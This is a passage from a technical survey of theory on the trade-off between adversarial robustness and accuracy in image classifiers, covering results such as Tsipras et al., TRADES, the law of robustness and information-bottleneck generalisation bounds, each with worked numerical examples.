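The proofs that stability improves generalisation start from a network that already fits its training data with a wide margin. They do not show that such a network exists for a given task, or how hard it is to find. The claim that robustness reduces accuracy can therefore mean that no classifier for the task is both accurate and robust, that finding one takes more data or parameters, or that present training methods fail to find one even with enough of both. The literature often fails to distinguish these claims, although evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

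### A task with no accurate and robust classifier

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on an artificial task. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

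Let $p$ be 0.95, let $d$ be 3,072, the number of colour values in the frog image, and let $\eta$ be $3/\sqrt d \approx 0.054$. The sign of a single weak feature agrees with the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.018, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An adversary who can shift each feature by $2\eta \approx 0.108$ can change every weak feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is $\pm 1$, so a shift of this size cannot flip its sign.

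The theorem covers every possible classifier. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget of at least $2\eta$,

$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1 - \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%.

The proof compares attacked inputs with unmodified ones. If an attack reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like an unmodified input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore gets the attacked input right only as often as it gets those unmodified inputs wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the clean data, so a classifier with 1% clean error can be wrong on at most a fifth of them. Under attack, inputs that look like this make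 up 95% of the data, and the classifier is right on at most a fifth of them, which limits its accuracy under attack to $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$.

This argument doesn't involve a training set, so more data can't help. However, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the adversary, which is only about five points below the best clean accuracy. Ordinary training does not find this classifier. Tsipras and colleagues show that, for slightly larger $\eta$, a standard linear classifier trained on the ordinary loss has clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, whereas minimising the adversarial loss gives accuracy $p$ on both.

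The robust classifier ignores the weak features, even though they are not nuisances and together reveal the label almost perfectly. This conflicts with the view that a good network is robust because it discards what it does not need. The attack also arguably changes the correct label. An observer who knew the whole distribution would usually assign an attacked input to the other class, but robust error is still measured against the original label.

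### Clean error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier classifies correctly but that lie within the budget $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

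The equation holds for every classifier and does not imply a trade-off, because both terms can be zero. To show that the two terms can conflict, Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. The classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts $+1$ has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. The terms conflict here because the perturbation budget is large enough to reach points whose correct label is different.

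The split leads to a training method, TRADES. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\},$$

where $f$ is a score whose sign is the answer, and $\phi$ is a smooth stand-in for counting errors. The first term rewards correct answers. The other involves no label and only penalises scores that change within the budget, so a constant classifier can satisfy it. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on this stability. In the striped example, minimising the sum leads to the accurate classifier for very large $\lambda$ and to the constant one for very small $\lambda$.

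Using the same perturbation budget at every input makes the conflict between robustness and accuracy look worse than it need be. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) instead requires the best possible clean accuracy and then maximises robustness within that constraint, with a radius that varies from point to point. For small budgets, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bound the input-space distance between robust classifiers and the most accurate one. If the model can represent very complicated boundaries, this distance is at most of order $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt\varepsilon$, depending on how regular the ideal boundary is. The loss of accuracy also depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary.

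### A classifier that takes more data to learn

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) count the examples needed to learn an accurate and robust classifier on a task where one exists. An input with label $y$ is $y\theta$ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates, where $\theta$ is a vector of length $\sqrt d$ that the learner does not know. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, enough to hide the signal in any single coordinate.

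One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies it by its label to get a weight vector $w$, then labels new inputs by the sign of the score $w^\top x$. In this score, the signal adds up over the coordinates while the noise mostly cancels. An adversary can shift the score by up to $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and noise in the weights makes that sum large. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in each weight by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

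For example, let $d$ be 10,000, every entry of $\theta$ be $\pm 1$, and $\sigma$ be 5. A classifier learned from one example has a typical score of 10,000 for the right class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost always right. An adversary with a budget of 0.25 can subtract about 10,200 from this score, which reduces robust accuracy to about one half. With four examples, the adversary can subtract only about 5,400, the standard deviation falls to about 1,350, and robust accuracy is above 99.9%.

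The number of training examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the input dimension $d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples suffice for 99% robust accuracy when the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, no learning algorithm achieves appreciably better robust accuracy on average than a constant answer. At a fixed budget, a hundredfold increase in dimension raises the number needed about tenfold, while a single example still gives good clean accuracy.

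The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In their other model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with a class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example suffices again. Rounding makes the classifier exactly invariant to small changes, which carry no information about the label, so the invariance does not reduce accuracy. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network gave close to the best robustness then known to perturbations of up to 0.1. A rounding layer is less suited to colour photographs, whose intermediate values matter.

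### A smooth fit needs more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that robustness can also require a larger model. A model generally needs about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ data points, but their law of robustness shows that a smooth fit in $d$ dimensions takes about $nd$. Let $\sigma^2$ now be the noise in the labels, meaning the part of their variance that the inputs do not explain, and let $p$ be the number of parameters. If a function's mean squared error on the training set is at most $\sigma^2 - s$, then with high probability

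$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{s}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The square root is 55 with 50,000 parameters, 10 with 1.5 million, and 1 with 154 million.

The law has three assumptions:

- The parameters have bounded size, and small changes in them change the function only slightly.
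- The labels contain noise, so $\sigma^2$ is positive.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of distributions that do. This means that every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its average on almost all inputs: $\mathbb{P}(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t) \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$ for some constant $c$.

Points spread evenly over a sphere in high dimension $d$ satisfy isoperimetry. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore cannot take both the values $+1$ and $-1$ often, and at least one of them occurs with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. If $n$ such points have random $\pm1$ labels, the chance that a given function fits them all is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can compute roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$. This bound is tiny unless $L$ is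 at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that about $nd$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit. Their construction stores every training input with its label, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, and places a smooth bump of radius 1 around each input, with its height set to the label. Random points on the sphere are almost certainly more than 1 apart, so no bump changes the output at another training input. The resulting function is smooth and fits the training data perfectly, but a new random point is also almost certainly more than 1 away from every stored input, so the function outputs zero there. The law therefore concerns fitting, and a model that meets its size requirement may not generalise at all.

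A function's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope anywhere, so a large one need not mean that typical inputs have adversarial examples nearby. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a classifier that fits noisy labels, that distance is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ in high dimensions, so a stable fit again needs about $nd$ parameters. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, this distance does not change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The proof covers finite sets of classifiers with isoperimetric inputs, and the paper extends it to infinite sets by using a different measure based on score margins.

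The law can fail without the limit on parameter size. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with huge weights that violate it. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that two-layer networks with piecewise linear activations obey the law however large their weights are. Such a network with $m$ neurons has about $md$ parameters, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and a smooth fit needs roughly one neuron per training example.

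The law is much less informative as a numerical limit. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) quotes the original theorem with its constants, which include a factor of 1/512 and the condition $ns^2 \ge 6561\ln(8/\delta)$ for a failure probability of $\delta$. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, $s$ must be at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, so the labels would have to be almost pure noise. Even then, with as many parameters as examples and $c = 1$, the theorem guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least about 0.05. This is weaker than the lower bound of 1 that holds for any function that outputs $+1$ and $-1$ at two points of the unit sphere.

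Bubeck and Sellke compare the scaling with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. When Mądry and colleagues trained MNIST networks of different sizes adversarially, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, the predicted size $nd$ is 1 to 10 million parameters, much closer to these sizes than the classical rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. But the effective dimension is a guess, and the experiments measured robustness on test data under $\ell_\infty$ changes, whereas the law concerns training error and the $\ell_2$ norm. The law also applies only to models that fit the noise, so stopping training earlier could avoid the size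 requirement.

### From the law of robustness to robust generalisation

Bubeck and Sellke left the relation between their law and robust accuracy on new data as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards it. Suppose that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has a training loss of at most $\sigma^2 - s$, and that an adversary may move each input by a distance $\rho$. Each move changes the output by at most $L\rho$, so the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2 - s} + L\rho)^2$. On new data, no function can have an expected loss below the noise $\sigma^2$. Therefore

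$$\text{robust test loss} - \text{robust training loss} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\sigma^2 - s} + L\rho\big)^2.$$

If the noise is 0.25, the training loss is 0.04, $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, then the robust training loss is at most 0.09 and the gap is at least 0.16. A smooth function that has fitted noise looks more robust on its training data than on new data.

More and colleagues then ask how smooth a function can be if it fits the noise. Taking all functions with a given Lipschitz constant together, they find that $L$ must grow at least in proportion to $n^{1/d}$. This is the same order as the bound in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), which drops the assumption of isoperimetry and does not consider an adversary. When they consider only functions whose average squared robust loss is at most $r$, the bound changes and depends on the perturbation radius:

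$$L \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2 - s} + 2C_d D\, n^{-1/d} + \rho\sqrt{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta \approx s - 2C_d\, n^{-1/d} - 2C_d\sqrt{r/n}.$$

Here $D$ is the diameter of the input space, $C_d$ is an unspecified constant that depends on the dimension, and $\Delta$ also contains a small term for the confidence level. The bound holds only if $\Delta$ is positive.

Neither result constrains image classifiers much. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004. In the other bound, $s$ is at most 1, so even if $C_d$ were only 1, $\Delta$ could be positive only with more than $2^d$ examples, which is about a trillion at an effective dimension of 40. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, which More and colleagues say would enter only under a further assumption such as isoperimetry. They treat only squared loss and report no experiments. Their proof links smooth overfitting to a gap in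 robust loss, but it remains open whether a larger model is more robust on new data.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image classification. Suppose that any two possible pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and that a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible picture. If a picture of a frog is changed by at most $r$, it is still within $r$ of the original and at least $r$ from any picture of another class, so this classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to $r$. Its scores also change slowly around the data, with a local Lipschitz constant of $1/r$.

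They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distances between pictures of different classes in four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into broader ones.

| Dataset | Usual budget $\varepsilon$ | Distance needed, $2\varepsilon$ | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
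| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, the closest pair is farther apart than the budget requires. CIFAR-10 would satisfy the condition for budgets up to 27/255.

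This rules out overlapping classes as an explanation for why robust networks fail on these particular pictures, and the striped example clearly does not describe the pictures. The evidence is weaker for the distribution that the pictures come from, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues has overlapping classes, because normal distributions extend to infinity. But a finite sample would not reveal the overlap. If one drew 50,000 examples from that task with 3,072 weak features, the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 3 apart. The condition requires only 0.22, so the sample would easily meet it even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

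The proof also uses the set of all possible frog pictures, which nobody has. With only the training pictures, its rule becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier, and a test frog can be far from all of them and still be closer to a bird than to any frog. Human vision gives a more convincing reason to expect an accurate and robust classifier for photographs, since people recognise them well and hardly notice changes of 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that people ignore. So a robust classifier plausibly exists, but it is less clear that one can match the best clean accuracy.

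Even if a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 93% of training images correctly under a 10-step PGD attack, but only 44% of test images. The network could evidently fit its training data robustly, but that robustness generalised poorly. This is what one would expect if robust learning needs more data, as it does in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the amount of training data.

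Training methods are also partly responsible. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to TRADES without adding data. On CIFAR-10, in the setting with the most weight on robustness, accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. On SVHN, the two figures rose from 58.1% to 63.2% and from 91.8% to 93.5%. Since both improved, the original networks had not reached an unavoidable trade-off. But dropout closed only a small part of the gap on CIFAR-10, and the experiment cannot show whether better training or more data would close the rest.

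## The information-theoretic argument for discarding input information

The information-theoretic argument concerns how much information a network keeps about an image, measured in bits, whereas proofs about margins and Lipschitz constants concern distances between images. According to this argument, a good network keeps the information that reveals the label and discards the rest, which makes it invariant to variation that is irrelevant to the label and less prone to overfitting.

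### What the bottleneck objective rewards

Let $z$ be a representation of the picture $x$, possibly with some randomness in it. It is sufficient for the label $y$ if $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$, so that it has lost nothing about the label. It is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller $I(z;x)$. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to trade these two aims against each other. In the form used by Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, the objective to minimise is

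$$H(y \mid z) + \beta\, I(z;x),$$

where $H(y \mid z)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once $z$ is known, and $\beta$ is the price of each bit about the picture.

Suppose a picture consists of four independent fair bits. One is the label, frog or bird. The other three are nuisances: which side the animal stands on, which way it faces, and whether the background is dark.

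| What $z$ keeps | $I(z;x)$ | $H(y \mid z)$ | Nuisance bits kept | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 0 | 3 | $4\beta$ |
| Label and side | 2 | 0 | 1 | $2\beta$ |
| Label alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | $\beta$ |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the best representation is the label alone. Above 1, the penalty for a bit about the picture exceeds the reward for a bit about the label, so the best representation is a constant, as in the all-frog network.

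If the labels are noisy, storing less information about the input also means storing less about the label. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, analyse the case where $x$ is a single fair bit and the label $y$ agrees with it with a fixed probability. If that probability is 90%, $x$ carries 0.53 bits of information about $y$. Flipping $x$ at random 10% of the time before storing it as $z$ reduces $I(z;x)$ from 1 bit to 0.53, but also reduces $I(z;y)$ from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

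Photographs are closer to the four-bit example, since the picture nearly always determines the label. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) points out that when the input determines the label, every layer of an error-free network holds all the information about the label. The layers differ only in how much other information they keep, so there is no strict trade-off between compression and prediction from one layer to the next.

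### Why a minimal representation is invariant to nuisances

For Achille and Soatto, a nuisance is any random variable $n$ that affects the picture but has $I(y;n) = 0$, and $z$ is invariant to it if $I(z;n) = 0$. Their main proposition states that if $z$ is sufficient and depends on $n$ only through $x$, then

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y).$$

The proof takes three steps. Processing the picture cannot create information, so $z$ knows no more about $y$ and $n$ together than about $x$:

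$$I(z;x) \ge I(z;y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y \mid n).$$

Because $y$ and $n$ are independent, knowing $n$ cannot make $z$ less informative about the label, so $I(z;y \mid n) \ge I(z;y)$. Since $z is sufficient for $y$, $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$, and substituting this gives the result.

In the four-bit example $I(x;y)$ is 1, so the bound on nuisance bits is $4 - 1 = 3$ for the representation that keeps everything, $2 - 1 = 1$ for the one that keeps the label and the side, and $1 - 1 = 0$ for the label alone. The bound is exact in all three cases. Sufficiency is needed because a constant representation would give a bound of $0 - 1 = -1$, and mutual information cannot be negative.

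There is always at least one nuisance for which the bound is close to the truth. Achille and Soatto prove that a picture can always be written as a function of its label and one nuisance $n$. For instance, if all the pictures within each class are lined up, $n$ can be a picture's position in the line, as a fraction between 0 and 1. This position reveals nothing about the class, and the two together determine the picture. For this $n$, the bound holds with equality up to a residual of at most $H(y \mid x)$, which is zero when the picture determines the label. Any excess bits in $z$ must therefore be about some nuisance. But this $n$ includes everything about a picture except its class, so the excess need not concern an object's position, lighting or anything else a researcher had in mind.

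Statistical invariance is also weaker than exact invariance. Suppose that $z$ keeps the label and one further bit, which is 1 when "left" and "dark" are both true or both false, and 0 otherwise. This bit is independent of the side and independent of the background, so $I(z;n)$ is zero for each of them. Yet moving the frog to the other side always changes $z$. Treating side and background as a single nuisance reveals this dependence, because $z$ has 1 bit of information about the pair. A minimal representation in this example has no excess bits, so it is also invariant to the combined nuisance. More generally, if the picture determines the label and the network is deterministic, a sufficient and minimal $z$ takes exactly one value per class across all pictures that can occur.

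### Noise, narrow layers and depth

Achille and Soatto draw several corollaries about architecture. Suppose that a layer $z_1$ feeds a later layer $z_2$, and that little information can pass between them. If $z_2$ is still sufficient, then

$$I(z_2;n) \le I(z_1;z_2) - I(x;y).$$

In the four-bit example, a connection that passes only 2 bits leaves room for at most one nuisance bit. A pooling layer that shrinks the representation or noise, such as that from dropout, can create such a bottleneck. A number with variance 1 can convey at most half a bit once Gaussian noise of the same variance is added to it.

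Depth works in the same direction. Each layer sees the picture only through the layer before it, so information about a nuisance can fall from layer to layer but never rise. If the last layer is sufficient, it is at least as insensitive to nuisances as all the earlier ones. (Skip connections let information bypass a layer, but the argument still applies to whole blocks.)

The corollaries don't imply that a trained network will discard information, since a stack of invertible layers preserves all of its input. They also assume sufficiency, which Achille and Soatto note becomes harder to reach as networks grow. A narrow layer may discard some information about the label. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to the usual cross-entropy loss.

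### From information in the weights to overfitting

Nuisance information in $z$ describes a new input image, whereas overfitting concerns the training set. Achille and Soatto therefore introduce another quantity, $I(w;D)$, the information that the weights $w$ hold about the training set $D$. They split the expected training loss into the error that would remain even if one knew the true distribution, two terms for what the network fails to learn or to use, and a negative term for the label information it has memorised. Because this last term is negative, a network can lower its training loss by memorising labels. Adding $\beta\, I(w;D)$ to the loss penalises this memorisation.

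With random labels, memorisation should stop abruptly once $\beta$ exceeds 1. Memorising a random label drawn from ten classes takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, which lowers the loss by 3.3 bits and raises the penalty by $3.3\beta$. Achille and Soatto trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels and found an abrupt change from complete memorisation to almost none near $\beta = 1$, for training sets of various sizes. The change occurred at similar values of $\beta$ in very different architectures. With real labels, the network fitted the data without much overfitting over a wide range of $\beta$ above 1. This is good evidence that $\beta$, the coefficient on the information penalty, controls memorisation. It is weaker evidence about the total information stored in the weights, because the experiments replace $I(w;D)$ with an upper bound that has an arbitrary additive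 constant, and Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the resulting guarantee on test error is vacuous.

They also prove that, for one layer with noisy weights and uncorrelated inputs, the sum of $I(z;x)$ and a measure of dependence among the components of $z$ has lower and upper bounds that increase with the information in the weights. For several layers they prove only an upper bound, which may be loose. In a test on MNIST digits with ten small squares scattered over each image, a larger penalty on the information in the weights reduced the estimated information about the squares, while information about the digit stayed constant. The estimate came from another trained network, and its accuracy is not guaranteed.

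### A bound on the generalisation gap

An earlier conjecture tied the generalisation gap directly to the bits in a representation. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, give it as

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2^{I(x;z)} + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This resembles the bound of Xu and Mannor, with $2^{I(x;z)}$ in place of the number of cells.

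The conjecture fails if the network learns $z$ from the same training data. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showed this with an encoder (the part of the network that computes $z$) that memorises. A simple version outputs the correct class for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and "frog" for everything else. New pictures are almost never identical to training pictures, so $z$ is practically constant and $I(x;z)$ is about zero. With $\delta = 0.01$, the conjecture limits the gap to 0.8 percentage points, but the true gap is 90 points.

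Kawaguchi and colleagues first treat an encoder that does not depend on the training data, such as one trained on a different dataset. They prove that the gap is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(x;z \mid y) + 1}{n}}.$$

Here $I(x;z \mid y)$ is the information about the picture that $z$ holds beyond the label. In the four-bit example it is 3, 1 and 0 bits for the three sufficient representations, which is the number of nuisance bits each one keeps.

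This bound has no exponential, but "of order" omits factors that depend on the network and data. Apart from logarithms, these factors stay bounded as $n$ grows, but they can be large. Suppose $z$ takes $2^{20}$ equally likely values, the labels are coin flips, and the later layers memorise 50,000 of them. The true gap is then close to 50 percentage points, while the square root is only 2.

For an encoder learned from the training set $S$, the bound adds a term for the encoder itself. Let $\phi_l$ be the first $l$ layers and $z_l$ their output. With high probability the gap is at most the smallest value, over the layers, of

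$$G_l \sqrt{\frac{\big(I(x;z_l \mid y) + I(\phi_l;S)\big)\ln 2 + A_l}{n}} + \frac{B_l}{\sqrt n}.$$

$I(\phi_l;S)$ measures how much the encoder reveals about the training set. $G_l$ and $A_l$ are again bounded up to logarithms, and $B_l$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{I(\phi_l;S) + 1}$. The output layer has a simpler formula without $I(x;z_l \mid y)$. The memorising encoder no longer contradicts the bound, because if $G_l$ is 1, the square root exceeds 100 percentage points once the encoder holds more than about 1.4 bits per training example, and an encoder that stores whole pictures holds far more. Deeper layers tend to have fewer nuisance bits but a more data-dependent encoder, so the best layer may be at any depth.

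This supports the claim that discarding nuisance bits helps generalisation, provided that the network does not rely on memorising to discard them, but it does not show that discarding them is necessary. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to control generalisation error, but "not the only or necessary way". The generalisation gap can be small even when the upper bound is large, and Amjad and Geiger (2018) note in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the hidden layers of a good classifier need not have small $I(x;z)$.

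### How well the terms predict the gap

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether the terms in their bound predict the generalisation gap. They first trained 216 small networks to sort points in the plane into five classes, holding the estimated $I(x;z)$ roughly constant. The correlation with the gap in loss was 0.38 for $I(x;z \mid y)$ and 0.02 for the encoder term. Adding the rescaled encoder term to $I(x;z \mid y)$ raised the correlation only to 0.41.

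They then trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the architecture, weight decay, batch size and random seed. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) repeated this grid with a measure based on description length, the number of bits needed to write the weights down. If the weights have finite precision, this length is at least as large as the encoder term in Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound, so a short description implies a small encoder term. To estimate the description length, Yang, Shi and colleagues train a network on a growing part of the training set, add up its losses on each new block of labels before training on that block, and subtract the final network's training loss.

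| Measure, 540 CIFAR-10 networks | Linear correlation with gap in loss | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Information in all the weights | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| $I(x;z_l \mid y)$, smallest over layers | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| $I(x;z_l \mid y)$, average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Sum of encoder term and $I(x;z_l \mid y)$, smallest over layers | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Description-length measure | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The sum in the bound predicts the gap better than either part. However, its rank correlation with the gap is only slightly higher than that of the average of $I(x;z_l \mid y)$ (0.86 compared with 0.85), and averaging the sum over layers instead of taking the smallest value lowers its linear correlation to 0.28. These correlations also rely on estimates that depend on how much noise the experimenters add to each layer to make the measurements.

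The description-length measure does best, but partly because its definition is close to that of a generalisation gap. It is mainly the loss on examples that the network has not yet trained on, minus the training loss.

Yang, Shi and colleagues also derive a guarantee for a fixed pool of examples, split at random into $m$ for training and $n$ for testing. As stated, it cannot limit test error. For a deterministic training method, it allows any number of test errors whose probability under a random split is at least a certain threshold. That threshold is $\delta/2$ divided by the number of possible splits, or lower if the description-length measure is positive. If the network makes no training errors and gets every test example wrong, a random split puts all $n$ errors in the test set with probability one divided by the number of splits. This is above the threshold, so the guarantee allows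 a test error of 100%.

### Why fewer bits do not imply adversarial robustness

Mutual information ignores distance, and none of these results involves the size of a perturbation. The following example was invented for this report. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the input have two features, $10y$ and $0.01y$. One representation, $z_1$, is the sign of the large feature, and another, $z_2$, is the sign of the small one. Each holds 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label, so both are sufficient and minimal.

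$z_1$ tolerates any change smaller than 10, but $z_2$ tolerates only changes smaller than 0.01. An adversary who may change each feature by up to 8/255, about 0.031, therefore cannot affect $z_1$ but can always flip $z_2$. On unmodified inputs the two representations are identical, so any quantity computed from the joint distribution of inputs, labels and representations is the same for both.

Invariance to nuisances doesn't guarantee robustness. To flip $z_2$, the adversary subtracts 0.02 from the small feature when $y$ is $+1$ and adds 0.02 when $y$ is $-1$. This change reveals the label completely, so it isn't a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense, and the proposition doesn't cover it. A network also doesn't have to discard bits to be robust. A representation that keeps both features and a thousand nuisance bits is as robust as $z_1$ if the last layer uses only the large feature.

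Amjad and Geiger make the same point with two single-neuron networks that take inputs with two coordinates. Inputs of class 0 have a first coordinate between 0 and 0.5 and a second near 0. Inputs of class 1 have a first coordinate near 0 and a second between 0.5 and 1. One network adds the coordinates and compares the sum with 0.5, and the other compares the second coordinate with 0.25. The bottleneck objective has the same value for both. But if noise moves a class 1 input from $(0, 0.5)$ to $(0, 0.4)$, the first network misclassifies it and the second does not. Amjad and Geiger conclude that a network trained on the objective need not be robust, and that a simple decision rule need not be able to recover the class from $z$. Any one-to-one relabelling of the values of $z$ leaves the objective unchanged, even if it scatters the values belonging to each class.

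### When the information is infinite or constant

The argument is also hard to apply to ordinary deterministic networks, because $I(x;z)$ is often infinite. For example, if $x$ is a real number and $z = x/1000$, then $z$ determines every decimal place of $x$, and $I(x;z)$ is infinite. Amjad and Geiger prove that the information is also infinite for every hidden layer, for almost every choice of weights, if the input distribution has a continuous part and the activation function is, for example, tanh, the sigmoid or leaky ReLU. Ordinary ReLU sets all negative values to zero, which can give different inputs the same output and sometimes leaves the information finite.

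Real image files contain finitely many values, so $I(x;z)$ is finite, but it is often useless. For 50,000 equally likely training images, it is $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits as long as no two of them have exactly the same representation. It changes only when the representations of two images merge or separate, so its gradient with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot optimise it. With ten equally common classes, Achille and Soatto's bound then allows $15.6 - 3.3 = 12.3$ bits of nuisance information at every layer that keeps the images distinct, however tightly each class's representations cluster.

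One reply is to sort the activations into bins before counting bits. The result is finite but depends on the choice of bins. A value spread evenly between 0 and 1 holds about 3.3 bits with ten bins and about 10 bits with a thousand. If the network divides that value by 100, it always falls into the first of the ten bins, and the measured information drops to zero even though the network has discarded nothing. Binned information therefore partly measures how closely the activations cluster, which affects how to interpret experiments that report compression during training. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) adds that binning breaks down in high dimensions.

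Kawaguchi and colleagues offer a more principled version. Their bound still holds with binned information if one adds twice the largest change in loss that the binning can cause. Wider bins lower the bit count but raise this extra term, so widening them cannot shrink the bound indefinitely. The width that keeps the extra term small is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the later layers and the loss, so a network with a larger constant needs finer bins and usually has more bits to count. This relates bits to distance in a hidden layer rather than between pictures.

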